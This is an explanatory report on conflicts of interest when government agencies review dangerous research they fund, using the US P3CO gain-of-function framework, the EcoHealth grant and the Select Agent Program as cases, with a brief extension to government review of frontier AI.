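# Conflicts of Interest When Governments Review the Dangerous Research They Sponsor

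## Agencies that both pay for dangerous research and review it

Governments pay for some research that could do great harm if it went wrong, including laboratory work on viruses that could start a pandemic. Often the agency that wants a project done and will pay for it, or its parent department, also judges whether the project is safe enough to do, which creates a conflict of interest.

In 2018, for example, officials of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) reviewed two proposals from laboratories in Wisconsin and the Netherlands for experiments that could make H5N1, a deadly bird flu virus, more dangerous to people. The money was to come from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which is part of HHS. NIH had first funded both projects in 2013, and a government-wide funding pause affected them a year later, according to *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), an audit by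 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress. Francis Collins, NIH's director at the time, said in a statement (NIH, 2019) that NIH was already considering the proposals for funding when it sent them to the HHS officials. The officials found the research acceptable and suggested changes, which NIH wrote into the awards.

The public learned of the approvals only when the journal *Science* reported them in early 2019. In *The Washington Post*, opponents of the research attacked the government's silence. HHS and NIH then publicized the two projects but did not release the risk reviews, according to a later *Science* story excerpted in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *After criticism, federal officials to revisit policy for reviewing risky virus experiments*.

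Secrecy was one complaint. Another problem, which publication alone would not have fixed, was that NIH made the final decision about research it wanted done. Collins called such experiments "crucial to staying ahead of the naturally evolving virus." NIH staff picked out the proposals that needed special review, a step known as referral. Officials of NIH's parent department then gave NIH advice that was not binding. All of them may have acted carefully and in good faith, but an outsider could not tell whether people with no stake in the decision would have made the same one.

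### What gain-of-function research is

The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) defines gain of function as any genetic mutation that gives an organism a new or enhanced ability. Such mutations occur naturally all the time, which is partly why people can catch flu repeatedly. Scientists also produce them on purpose, and most of that work is uncontroversial. The dispute is about the small part in which researchers make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. US rules issued in 2017, known as the P3CO framework, set up the HHS review for this part. They used the term "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen" for a pathogen that could cause a pandemic and that researchers have made more transmissible or virulent.

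The standard example dates from 2011. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Studies of H5N1 bird flu to require strict reviews*, the virologists Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin separately reported making strains of H5N1 that could spread between ferrets through the air. NIH had funded both studies, and the proposals that HHS reviewed in 2018 came from the same two laboratories. Flu researchers use ferrets as stand-ins for people because ferrets' respiratory systems are similar to ours. In nature, H5N1 occasionally passes from birds to people but very rarely between people. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimated death rate of about 60% among known human cases in the early 2000s, compared with about 1.1% for COVID-19 in the United States.

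Health agencies pay for dangerous research mainly because it can give early warning of a pandemic. If scientists know which mutations let H5N1 travel through the air, they can look for those mutations in wild strains and start on vaccines before an outbreak. *Why The Scientific Debate Over A UW Bird Flu Study Isn't Going Away* (Cushman, 2019) described the Wisconsin experiments as a possible foundation for an early warning system for flu pandemics. Some virologists think that restrictions on this research have already done damage. Felicia Goodrum of the University of Arizona told the Los Angeles Times that without it, "we're just flying in the dark" on H5N1 (*Restrictions on gain of function research have hobbled H5N1 bird flu fight*, 2024).

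An enhanced virus could escape through an accident or be stolen, or somebody could use a published paper as a recipe. Well-funded government laboratories can lose track of the dangerous material they hold. *High-Containment Laboratories*, GAO testimony to Congress (Denigan-Macauley, 2017), described a Defense Department laboratory that unknowingly shipped live anthrax to nearly 200 other laboratories over 12 years, and decades-old vials of smallpox found in 2014 in a storage room on NIH's campus. Nobody fell ill in either case, and neither involved gain-of-function research.

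The evidence on benefits is more divided than the evidence on risks. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) draws on a literature review and interviews with eight experts. Seven said that the research had advanced knowledge of pathogens, and seven said that it can pose safety and security risks. They split four to four on whether it had helped produce vaccines or treatments. None of the publications reviewed identified an illness or outbreak that had definitively come from this research. One expert said that it had caused the COVID-19 pandemic "beyond a reasonable doubt," but the other seven did not share this view.

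This uncertainty is a large part of why the choice of reviewer matters. The Congressional Research Service notes that some researchers doubt any risk-benefit assessment can settle the matter, because data are missing, the benefits and harms lie in the future, and people differ in how much risk they will accept. A reviewer who cannot calculate the answer has to use judgment, and an interest in the outcome can affect that judgment without anybody noticing.

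The framing of a question also leaves room for judgment. Under the 2017 rules, scientists had to convince the HHS reviewers that no safer method would answer their question equally well. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch pointed out in Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* (2017) that some questions "can uniquely be answered with dangerous experiments." A proposal built around such a question automatically passes that test. The reviewer must then decide whether the question is worth asking, and an agency that has funded work on it for years has in effect already decided that it is.

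### Personal and institutional conflicts of interest

A personal conflict of interest belongs to one reviewer, who may, for example, have worked in the laboratory that is applying or own shares in a company that would profit. The usual remedy is recusal, which means that the reviewer withdraws and someone without a stake takes her place.

An institutional conflict of interest comes from the reviewing body's own mission, budget or reputation. Even if no member of the 2018 review group had a personal tie to either laboratory, each worked for a department whose research arm had paid for this line of work and publicly defended it. Recusal doesn't remove that conflict, because an official's replacement comes from the same department and answers to the same superiors. If all the officials step aside, nobody is left to do the review.

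The current U.S. rules address reviewers' personal conflicts of interest but not the university's own. Under the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), universities that propose potentially dangerous gain-of-function work with federal money must set up a review committee of at least five experts, none of whom may have a conflict of interest with the research under review. This rule is sensible, but the university that creates the committee also stands to receive the grant.

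A whole institution can do something like recuse itself if another can step in. The Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, is split between the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Agriculture Department's animal and plant health service. Both agencies run laboratories that the program oversees. To reduce the conflict, the agriculture side leads inspections of CDC's laboratories. Denigan-Macauley considered this an improvement but reported that the program had mostly adopted measures to reduce conflicts after outsiders complained, and had never formally assessed whether they worked.

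Many institutional conflicts start with a dual mandate, a duty in law or policy both to promote an activity and to oversee its safety. The classic American example is the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress moved regulation to a separate body in 1974. NIH is a milder case. It mainly conducts and funds medical research, but the 2017 rules also made it responsible for identifying proposals too dangerous to fund without further review. HHS, its parent department, conducted that review. Because HHS also leads the federal response to epidemics, it would have to deal with the consequences of an escaped virus, so not all of its interests favor approval.

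NIH's interests can also change. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (July 2026) welcomed an outright ban on federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, seven years after Collins had defended the bird flu experiments. Whatever the merits of the ban, an agency that has publicly committed itself against a kind of research is no more neutral about it than one that has committed itself in favor. A conflict of interest is therefore a reason to check an agency's decisions for bias in either direction, but it does not prove that they are biased.

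The same question now arises for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, because governments have begun to look for dangers in a technology in which they also have a stake. The 2026 pathogen policy has the White House science office convene a group of agencies to monitor advances where AI meets biology. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) described this group as a new oversight body, though the policy gives it no power to stop anything. A government can have several kinds of stake in AI, and each can bias its review in a different way. If it funds a model, it has chosen the project and will be embarrassed if the model turns out to be unsafe. If it promotes its AI industry, it has promised growth that delays would make harder to deliver. If it is a customer, its staff may come to depend on a model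 that a safety order would take away. If it has invested in the developer, the same order could cost it money.

### The five elements of effective oversight

Designing or judging a safety review requires more than asking whether the reviewers seem honest. GAO developed five elements of effective oversight for fields in which accidents are unlikely but could have far-reaching effects, and it has applied them to nuclear safety, oil and gas, and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. The definitions below follow Denigan-Macauley, and the examples come from her account of the Select Agent Program in 2017.

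| Element | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | The overseer is structurally distinct and separate from the entities it oversees. | Both halves of the program sat inside agencies with registered laboratories of their own. |
| Ability to perform reviews | The overseer has the access and working knowledge to check compliance. | Inspectors spent time counting vials, although a thief could take a little from a vial and grow more without changing the count. |
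| Technical expertise | The overseer has enough staff who can make sound safety and security assessments. | The program had taken steps to hire more staff but still had gaps in its workforce and training. |
| Transparency | The overseer gives key information to the people whom the work most affects. | The program had published more about laboratories and violations since 2016, but the information remained limited. |
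| Enforcement authority | The overseer has clear and sufficient power to make entities comply. | The program had the power to compel laboratories but was still dealing with complaints that it used the power inconsistently. |

GAO drew these five elements from its earlier audits. They describe how an overseer should be set up, so a body could satisfy all five and still make bad decisions. The elements also depend on one another. For example, when GAO applied them to the P3CO framework in 2023, it could not tell whether the HHS reviewers had the right expertise, because HHS kept the group's membership confidential. HHS did this because staff had received threats over their perceived involvement in gain-of-function research.

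Independence is the hardest of the five to apply, because it depends on whom the reviewer is overseeing. HHS was plainly separate from the laboratory in Wisconsin, but NIH, which decided to pay for the experiments, is part of HHS. In its 2023 audit, GAO found shortcomings in the P3CO framework on the ability to perform reviews and on transparency, but reported none on independence. It cited White House guidance that suggested only that the reviewing office should not report to the head of the unit proposing to fund the work.

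*Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority* (2025), from Texas A&M's Bush School, sets a much stricter standard. Under it, a fully independent oversight agency must be separate from any department or agency that "funds, conducts, or promotes life sciences research." HHS would clearly not meet this standard. The standard is closer to structural separation, which means placing review in a body that the sponsor does not direct, staff or fund. It also fits the problem better, because the decision that needs checking is the sponsor's own decision to go ahead.

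## Following a proposal through the P3CO review to find who decides

The office formally in charge of a safety review may not be the one that decides whether a project goes ahead. To find an institutional conflict of interest, it helps to follow a single proposal from submission to the end of the research and list every decision, who makes it, who employs them and whether anyone can overrule them. Although the government has since replaced the P3CO framework, it is a useful example because its rules were short and auditors and critics have examined how officials applied them.

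### The six decisions in a P3CO review

HHS's *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017) split the review between the agency funding the research and HHS itself. In practice the funder was the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH most involved in research on potential pandemic pathogens. The table below follows a proposal from an outside laboratory, such as a university's, and adds details from GAO's 2023 audit and the HHS Office of Inspector General's 2023 audit, *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor*.

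| Decision | Who made it | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Is the science good enough? | Panels mainly of scientists from outside government, then an advisory council at the institute | Only proposals with scientific merit could go to HHS for safety review. |
| Does the proposal need special safety review? | NIAID program staff, then a committee of NIAID staff and leaders | If they decided against referral, HHS did not review the proposal. |
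| Does it meet the criteria for approval? | A group of HHS officials | The group could examine only what the funder had referred. |
| What should HHS recommend? | The same group | NIAID had to consider the advice but could reject it. |
| Should the project get money, and on what conditions? | NIAID | NIAID reported its decision to the HHS group and the White House science office. |
| Are the researchers keeping to the conditions? | NIAID grant staff, who relied mainly on the researchers' own reports | NIAID could add conditions or suspend the grant. |

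The outside scientists judged merit, while the HHS group judged safety. HHS officials told GAO that the group's advice was not binding because the National Security Council had determined, while the White House was drafting its guidance in 2017, that only the funding agency could award the money and attach conditions to it. That determination concerns who may award grants and is no reason to think that the funder is the best judge of safety.

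NIH's roles overlapped even more for research in its own laboratories, which it both sponsored and conducted. A committee of NIH officials decided whether to refer those projects for P3CO review. NIH's written policy did not require the committee to check them for enhanced potential pandemic pathogens until September 2022, nearly five years after the framework took effect.

### How the HHS group judged proposals

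A proposal had to meet all eight of the framework's criteria. If it failed any of them, the group had to recommend against funding. In shortened form, the criteria were:

1. Independent experts have found the research scientifically sound.
2. The pathogen is a credible source of a future human pandemic.
3. The potential benefits to society justify the potential risks.
4. No feasible, equally effective method could answer the same question with less risk.
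5. The researchers and their institution have shown that they can work safely and securely and respond quickly to accidents or security breaches.
6. The reviewers expect the researchers to communicate the results responsibly.
7. The type of funding lets the government manage the risks and oversee the work throughout.
8. The research is ethically justifiable.

The second criterion makes danger a condition of approval, presumably to rule out experiments on threats that nature is unlikely to produce, because preparing for those would bring little benefit. The decision depends mostly on the third criterion, for which the framework has no scale or threshold. The group could also recommend approval on condition that the researchers changed certain experiments or took extra precautions.

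HHS has published a short record of the four projects that NIH referred. The reviewers found the two 2018 bird flu projects acceptable with changes. In 2019, they judged the enhanced-pathogen part of an influenza program unacceptable as proposed. NIAID had that part removed and funded the rest. The fourth project, referred in 2024, consisted mainly of enhanced-pathogen work, which the reviewers also judged unacceptable, and NIAID funded none of the project. In its 2026 report, GAO counted three projects as acceptable after changes or removals and one as unfunded.

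On this account, the group objected to the most dangerous part of two of the four projects, and NIAID accepted both objections. Four cases are too few to establish a rejection rate, however, and the official accounts of the 2019 project disagree. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Global Pandemics* (2022), the reviewers approved it with additional safety measures, and the project later switched to methods that did not involve enhanced pathogens. GAO reported much the same in 2023. According to HHS's later record, the reviewers objected to the experiments. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right because HHS has not published the review.

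Two critics, Inglesby and Lipsitch (2020), had asked for such documents years earlier. In *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*, they argued that HHS should name its reviewers and publish their assessment of risks and benefits, including any dissent, before it released any money. They accepted that NIH keeps reviews of ordinary grants private, since a wrong choice there means only that a better project goes unfunded. But they thought the public has a stronger claim to see the reasoning when the proposal is for an experiment on a pandemic virus, because a wrong choice could kill people who had no part in the decision.

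HHS defended confidentiality by citing threats against staff, and it also told GAO that it did not want to expose researchers' intellectual property. NIH said that reviewers need privacy to criticize proposals candidly. These concerns are reasonable, but they do not justify withholding everything. GAO pointed out that NIH already publishes how it selects its ordinary peer reviewers and what qualifications they need. It recommended that HHS publish similar information about the P3CO group and explain how the group applied its criteria, leaving out sensitive details. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendation, and GAO reported that HHS had not acted on it by December 2025.

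Inglesby and Lipsitch also objected to who employed the reviewers. They wanted most reviewers to be free of institutional conflicts of interest, including employment by the funding agency, its parent or a sister agency. Universities and nonprofit organizations could supply the experts instead. Inglesby and Lipsitch conceded that full independence might not be practical, partly because the White House guidance called for the funder's perspective in the review. Gerald Parker of Texas A&M University, who had held senior military and federal government posts, made a broader argument at a 2024 Senate hearing. He called for a new authority whose oversight would be independent of program funding, according to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Risky Research* (2025).

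The group's chair had told GAO that its members were HHS officials with the right technical expertise. That addresses doubts about their competence, but it also confirms the critics' point that they work for HHS. The framework did allow nonvoting members from other departments.

### Why referral matters most

Even if HHS had replaced every member of the group with an outside expert, the group could still have reviewed only what NIAID sent it. A simple calculation illustrates how much this matters, using invented numbers because nobody has published the real ones.

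Suppose 100 proposals meet the framework's definition and 40 of them are too dangerous to fund. NIAID staff refer 30% of the 100, and the dangerous proposals are as likely to be referred as the others. About 12 of the 40 dangerous proposals reach the HHS group. If the group makes no mistakes and NIAID always follows its advice, the review stops all 12, which is 30% of the dangerous proposals. The other 28 go to an ordinary funding decision without special review.

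More generally, the share of dangerous proposals that the review stops is *r* × *s*, where *r* is the share that staff refer and *s* is the share of those referred that the review then stops. If *r* is only 30%, better reviewers can't make up for it, because raising *s* from 80% to 100% raises the total only from 24% to 30%. Doubling *r* to 60% while *s* stays at 80% raises the total to 48%.

Real staff would not choose at random. They will refer more than 30% of the most dangerous work if they are good at recognizing it, but they may refer less if they hesitate to send away projects that their institute badly wants. Referring a harmless proposal is a much easier mistake to correct than failing to refer a dangerous one, because the HHS group can clear the harmless proposal after some delay but never learns about proposals that staff don't refer.

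Estimating the real referral rate requires knowing how many proposals met the definition. The nearest public figure comes from GAO's 2026 report. NIH officials said that from December 2017 to June 2024 the agency supported about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving pathogens and toxins listed in the government's policies on dual-use research of concern. Those policies cover research whose results someone could directly misuse to do serious harm. Comparing these hundreds of projects a year with the four referrals made in the framework's whole life is misleading for several reasons.

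A five-year project can appear in five of the annual figures, and NIH warned against adding them up. The figures include all supported work with a listed agent, whether or not the researchers try to make the agent more dangerous, and some listed agents are toxins, which cannot spread from person to person. They also leave out some research that could qualify, because the P3CO framework covered any pathogen that met its definition, including ones not on the list, such as the virus that causes COVID-19. Research that NIH was considering but had not yet funded is not counted either, although the framework applied to it.

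HHS agencies do collect a more useful number, the count of projects with listed agents that they expect to produce one of seven worrying effects, such as making a pathogen spread more easily. They regularly report this count to the White House but do not publish the reports. Officials at HHS's preparedness office, which coordinated the P3CO reviews, and at CDC told GAO they supported releasing general information about their risk reviews. Food and Drug Administration officials said they did not publish such information because nobody required them to. GAO recommended that HHS publish the outcomes of its risk reviews and the total number of higher-risk projects. HHS again neither agreed nor disagreed, but promised openness once a new review policy was in place.

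The framework may have prevented more dangerous work than its record of four cases suggests. NIAID's committee could let researchers choose among going to HHS for review, removing or changing the dangerous part, and submitting a new proposal. Some may have dropped risky experiments to avoid the extra review. The Congressional Research Service found no public data on how many projects researchers withdrew after referral.

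The rule's wording gave staff a lot of discretion. They had to refer research that they "reasonably anticipated" would create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, but the framework did not define "reasonably anticipated." One expert told GAO that some people could take the phrase to mean "more likely than not" and others "certain." An official who required certainty would hold back many proposals that an official using the "more likely than not" standard would refer.

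HHS and CDC officials agreed that the phrase was open to interpretation and that more clarity would help. NIH officials replied that the criteria were well defined and adequate. Yet NIAID had written its own referral guidance, which told staff to err on the side of inclusion. GAO took this as a sign that staff needed more clarity and recommended that HHS define the phrase. HHS took no position on the recommendation and pointed to an ongoing review by the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a federal advisory committee. By December 2025, HHS had not adopted a definition.

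The advisory board found another way the rule could miss dangerous work. To count as a potential pandemic pathogen, a microbe had to be both "likely highly transmissible" and "likely highly virulent." In a draft report quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Advisers call for greater NIH oversight of pathogens including coronavirus*, the board warned that too much emphasis on "highly" could cause officials to overlook some research. A virus that kills a small share of the people it infects can still kill a great many people if it spreads very easily.

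### The EcoHealth grant as a referral decision

A well-documented case of such a decision began in 2016, before the P3CO framework existed. In 2014, NIAID had given EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit, a grant to study the risk that bat coronaviruses would spread to people. EcoHealth passed part of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. By 2016, the government had paused funding for experiments that officials reasonably anticipated would make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the respiratory route. NIAID had to decide whether the pause applied to EcoHealth's work.

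The case is politically charged because some people suspect that the Wuhan laboratory caused the COVID-19 pandemic. The experiments at issue have no known connection to the pandemic. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, though highly critical of NIH, acknowledged that the viruses in the 2016 proposal were too genetically different to have produced the pandemic strain.

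According to the HHS Office of Inspector General, NIAID staff themselves told EcoHealth, after reading its progress report in May 2016, that its work might fall under the pause, and they asked for more information. The work involved chimeric viruses, which combine parts of different coronaviruses. EcoHealth answered that the planned MERS-like viruses were highly unlikely to be able to cause disease. It also offered to stop the work and inform NIAID if any new virus grew faster than a set limit.

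U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group, later obtained NIAID's internal emails through a lawsuit. In them, the program officer summarized the proposal for more than a dozen colleagues and asked whether they had concerns. A branch chief replied that the SARS-like viruses were "technically not covered by the pause." She thought the potential for gain of function lay in the MERS experiments, but was satisfied with EcoHealth's promise to stop. Several colleagues wrote that they had no concerns. On July 7 NIAID wrote to tell the organization that the pause did not apply, and made EcoHealth's promise a condition of the grant. After the letter had gone out, a senior official asked whether the Wuhan laboratory's containment facilities needed approval.

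Richard Ebright, a Rutgers University professor and longtime critic of gain-of-function research, told U.S. Right to Know that the branch chief's reading of the pause was a "deliberate misrepresentation." The quoted emails do not show an intent to deceive, and they may not record the whole discussion, since the HHS Office of Inspector General found the grant on the agenda of a weekly NIAID meeting that June. NIH has maintained that the project did not meet the criteria of the pause or the P3CO framework. The Inspector General's auditors did not judge whether NIH was scientifically correct, because they considered that beyond their expertise.

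NIAID had an institutional conflict of interest even if its answer was right, because it was paying for the research and also decided whether the restriction applied. It relied heavily on information from the grantee, and the safety condition depended on the grantee to notice and report a problem. NIAID staff asked questions and added a safeguard, but no outside reviewer had to agree that the work could continue.

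NIAID reviewed the grant again in 2018 under the P3CO framework and decided not to refer it to HHS. NIH officials later explained to GAO that the bat viruses had not been shown to infect people, so they were not potential pandemic pathogens, and that the experiments were not expected to make the viruses more virulent or transmissible in humans.

NIH's first reason depends on a narrow reading of the rule, in which the starting virus must already be a potential pandemic pathogen. The framework defined an enhanced pathogen as a potential pandemic pathogen "resulting from" the enhancement of "a pathogen," wording that does not require the original virus to be a pandemic threat. However, the Congressional Research Service also described the starting material as a potential pandemic pathogen. NIH's second reason holds under either reading if its prediction about the experiments was sound.

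NIAID left itself a way to reconsider by revising the grant's terms in 2018. EcoHealth had to report at once if a virus grew more than ten times as much as the natural strain, and further work might then need HHS review. A progress report that could have alerted NIAID was due in September 2019, and HHS rules required NIH to follow up within 30 days of a missed deadline. NIH did not ask for the report until July 2021, and EcoHealth submitted it that August.

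After reading the report, NIH concluded that one experiment had exceeded the limit and that EcoHealth should have reported it immediately. EcoHealth disputed that the experiment showed enhanced growth and said it had already described the work in the previous year's report. The HHS Office of Inspector General agreed with NIH that a progress report was not immediate notice, but found no evidence that NIH had clearly explained how and when to give it. The monitoring failure therefore also delayed a possible reconsideration of whether to refer the work for P3CO review.

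In 2020 NIAID staff spotted a possible reference to enhanced pathogens in another EcoHealth proposal. They asked EcoHealth for details, received an answer and decided within about a week that the framework did not apply. They did not send the proposal to NIAID's own review committee, even though the institute's guidance was to err on the side of sending proposals there. They did require EcoHealth to stop work and notify NIAID if the experiments had certain results. The Inspector General recommended that NIH check whether staff were following the guidance.

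## Testing whether sponsorship has biased a safety review

When NIAID staff decided not to refer the EcoHealth grant, they may have judged the science fairly, or they may have been lenient with a project their institute wanted. The written record would look much the same either way. To tell which happened, an investigator needs some idea of how a sponsor's interest could affect a review and what evidence it would leave.

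### How a sponsor's interest can affect a review

A research agency can count the grants it awards and the papers that result, but nobody can count the accidents that a safety review prevented. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) analyzed how people with several tasks respond when some are easier to measure than others. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers based on their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect creative thinking, which the tests did not measure.

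In the main version of their model, a worker cares about the total amount of effort but not how it is split between tasks. Suppose an official gains *a* from each hour spent getting research funded and *b* from each hour spent on safety. If *a* is greater than *b*, all the hours go to funding. The employer could raise *b*, but only by rewarding some visible sign of safety. If that sign depends heavily on luck, a worker who dislikes risk will want extra pay equal to ½ × *k* × *b*² × *v*, where *k* is the worker's aversion to risk and *v* is the variance that luck adds to the sign. When *v* is very large, rewarding safety costs too much. The employer may then do best to pay a fixed wage, with no reward for funding either, provided that the worker will do a reasonable job without a bonus.

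Reviewers are especially hard to judge by their safety records when accidents are rare. If a reviewer approves ten experiments a year, each with a 0.1% chance of disaster, there is about a 90% chance that ten years will pass without one. A more careful reviewer who halved the risk of every experiment would raise that only to about 95%. Their superiors would probably see two clean records and be unable to tell which reviewer had been more careful.

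Government officials mostly get fixed salaries, which should weaken the effect. But in *Socially Responsible Agencies*, Tirole (2023) draws on the political scientist James Q. Wilson to note that much of officials' motivation comes from concern for their careers, image and legacy. These also tend to depend on visible results.

Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, applies the same reasoning to whole agencies. He argues that agencies will systematically neglect goals that are hard to measure and that interfere with more measurable ones. His main case is the US Forest Service, which must supply timber and protect wildlife. Some observers accuse it of putting timber first. Such neglect can happen even if no industry has captured the agency and nobody is shirking. Biber also doubts that agencies can usually correct the imbalance themselves, because their history and their staff's professional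 outlook favor the main goal.

Even a safety program can give less attention to work that is hard to measure. Senior officials in the Federal Select Agent Program told GAO that inspectors could check security measures, such as door locks, much more easily than whether scientists were following safe procedures. Some laboratories complained about time-consuming checks that a nickname such as "Rob" matched a registered "Robert." Yet the program had received no reports of theft since 2003, and the recent high-profile incidents had been safety failures, according to the full 2017 audit that Denigan-Macauley summarized for Congress. The program also emphasized security because Congress had created it in response to terrorism.

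Careers and budgets can also favor the activity that an agency promotes. In *The economics of career concerns, part II* (1999), Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole modeled officials who work hard to build a reputation. They found that giving an agency several missions weakens this incentive, especially when outsiders are unsure which missions the agency is pursuing. Outsiders can hardly judge an official's performance if they don't know what she was trying to achieve. The Select Agent Program is a small example of budgets following the main mission. Its inspectors competed for training money with other scientists at their parent agencies, and priority went to scientists who were presenting their work at conferences, which inspectors rarely did.

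Reviewers may also depend on the sponsor for information. The program's agriculture side belongs to the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), whose inspectors sometimes relied on CDC inspectors to fill gaps in their knowledge, which is awkward when the laboratory under inspection belongs to CDC. Program officials said they tried to limit their reliance on their parent agencies' scientists, but they and many laboratories also valued the easy access to experts. The sponsor's scientists may well be right, but a reviewer who depends on them may not notice when they are wrong.

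Finally, past approvals give an agency a reputation to defend. If HHS had rejected the bird flu projects in 2018, that would have raised the question of why NIH had funded them before. It is not known whether this influenced the reviewers.

These arguments do not show that two agencies are always better than one. In the formal model in *Clarity or collaboration* (2017), pursuing several goals hurts performance, but one agency can still outperform two when the tasks need close coordination.

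When the missions conflict, it is better in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. Biber also considers having a second agency check the first. The second agency might be limited to commenting, as the HHS group was under the P3CO framework, or it might have the power to block a decision. Biber expects the power to block to enforce a minimum standard better, but also to lead to more disputes and litigation.

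### How bias changes a decision

Suppose an experiment would bring $10 million in benefits and has a 0.1% chance of causing a $20 billion loss. The expected loss is $20 million, twice the benefit, so the agency should refuse. But most of the harm would fall on people outside the agency, and officials may not give it full weight. If they count only a quarter of the expected loss, they compare $10 million in benefits with a $5 million loss and approve the experiment.

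The opposite error is likely when Congress and the press would blame an agency for an accident but give it no credit for a discovery. A safer experiment with the same benefit and a 0.01% chance of the same loss has an expected loss of $2 million, so society gains $8 million on balance by going ahead. An agency that counts none of the benefit will refuse this experiment and any other that carries risk.

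| How the agency counts | Riskier experiment (benefit $10 million, expected loss $20 million) | Safer experiment (benefit $10 million, expected loss $2 million) |
|---|---|---|
| All of the benefit and all of the loss | Refuses | Approves |
| All of the benefit and a quarter of the loss | Approves wrongly | Approves |
| None of the benefit and all of the loss | Refuses | Refuses wrongly |

More generally, an agency approves when *w* × benefit is greater than *c* × expected loss, where *w* and *c* are the shares of the benefit and the loss that it counts. Its decisions depend only on the ratio of *w* to *c*, so an agency that counts half of the benefit and half of the loss makes the same decisions as one that counts all of both.

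Excessive caution is harder to detect, because the benefits of a refused project never appear. Biber gives the example of the Food and Drug Administration, which must ensure that new drugs are safe and effective but also get them to patients quickly. Reporters can find patients harmed by a bad drug much more easily than patients a delayed drug would have helped.

Each biased agency in the table still gets one of the two decisions right. An unbiased reviewer could also wrongly approve the riskier experiment by estimating the chance of disaster at 0.04%, which would make the expected loss only $8 million. Because experts often disagree about such probabilities, one questionable approval is weak evidence of bias.

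### Inspectors who oversee their own agency's laboratories

The Select Agent Program has a similar conflict when it inspects CDC's and APHIS's own laboratories, although it does not decide which research to fund. For the 2017 audit, GAO examined the program's rules, inspection data and enforcement records. It interviewed officials, inspectors and representatives of 18 laboratories, and held a two-day meeting with 18 outside experts in fields that included microbiology, nuclear safety and aviation. It then compared this evidence with the five elements of effective oversight. Because the assessment was qualitative, GAO could identify weaknesses in the program's structure but could not measure how much those weaknesses biased inspections.

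GAO concluded that the program was not fully independent, although its inspectors were generally not in the same chain of command as their parent agency's laboratories. This separation was partly the result of earlier reforms. In 2003, CDC moved its half of the program to an office without registered laboratories. Until APHIS reorganized in 2013, its half reported to a director whose division included laboratories the program inspected.

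The main remaining safeguard was for each half of the program to lead inspections of the other's laboratories, but they did not always do so. In March 2015, they agreed that CDC would lead inspections at all laboratories owned by the Agriculture Department. APHIS still led at least three such inspections that year, including one at an APHIS laboratory. Officials said they had overlooked the change. The mistake may have been innocent, but the program had no procedure for catching it.

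Evidence about how the program treated different laboratories is harder to interpret. From 2003 through 2016, it suspended or revoked the registrations of ten laboratories, only one of which was federal. In December 2016, 29 of the 221 registered laboratories at biosafety level 3 (13%) were federal, as were five of the eight at level 4, the highest level.

If we take the 13% figure as a rough guide, a program that treated all laboratories alike would have about a 60% chance of suspending no more than one federal laboratory out of ten. A program that was only half as likely to suspend a federal laboratory would have about an 85% chance. The record is therefore compatible with either program. The comparison is crude, because the mix of laboratories may have changed since 2003 and federal ones may do more dangerous work.

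No federal laboratory had ever received a fine under the program's rules. The HHS Office of Inspector General, which can impose fines, had decided not to fine federal laboratories because it thought other penalties worked better and because the government would only be paying itself. This is unequal treatment, but it follows from a policy that applies to every federal laboratory, whichever agency owns it.

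The program's referrals for investigation are more troubling. It had referred various laboratories to the Inspector General for failing to kill pathogens completely before treating them as harmless, but it did not refer HHS laboratories over two such incidents in 2014. Two cases cannot establish a pattern, and the program had no consistent criteria for referral at the time, so carelessness could explain the difference as easily as favoritism could. By September 2017, the program had written guidance on when to refer violations.

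GAO also looked at how other regulators handle the conflict. Great Britain's Health and Safety Executive owns none of the laboratories it inspects. In Canada and Switzerland, the regulator belongs to the same department as some of the laboratories it regulates. Swiss officials dealt with this by permanently handing inspections of the laboratory concerned to another jurisdiction. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over the Atomic Energy Commission's regulatory work, assesses its reactor inspectors' objectivity and independence every year.

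These examples show that more separation is practical, but GAO did not test whether it reduced accidents. An independent regulator can still have limited powers. The British regulator, for example, cannot fine or prosecute other government bodies, although it can take other enforcement action against them.

HHS and the Agriculture Department accepted all 11 of GAO's recommendations. GAO later listed every one of the Denigan-Macauley recommendations as implemented. In December 2017, the program adopted a procedure under which CDC and APHIS lead inspections of each other's laboratories. Staff check compliance before and after each inspection. The procedure is narrower than the 2015 agreement, which covered laboratories throughout the Agriculture Department.

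An outside review completed in March 2019 made eight more recommendations on independence. By September 2020, the program had changed APHIS's reporting structure, documented how it makes decisions and started a quality assurance effort. A senior official said that an independent board would regularly assess the remaining risks. These steps improve procedure, but they do not show whether inspectors had been lenient before or became stricter afterwards.

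### Tests an outsider can run

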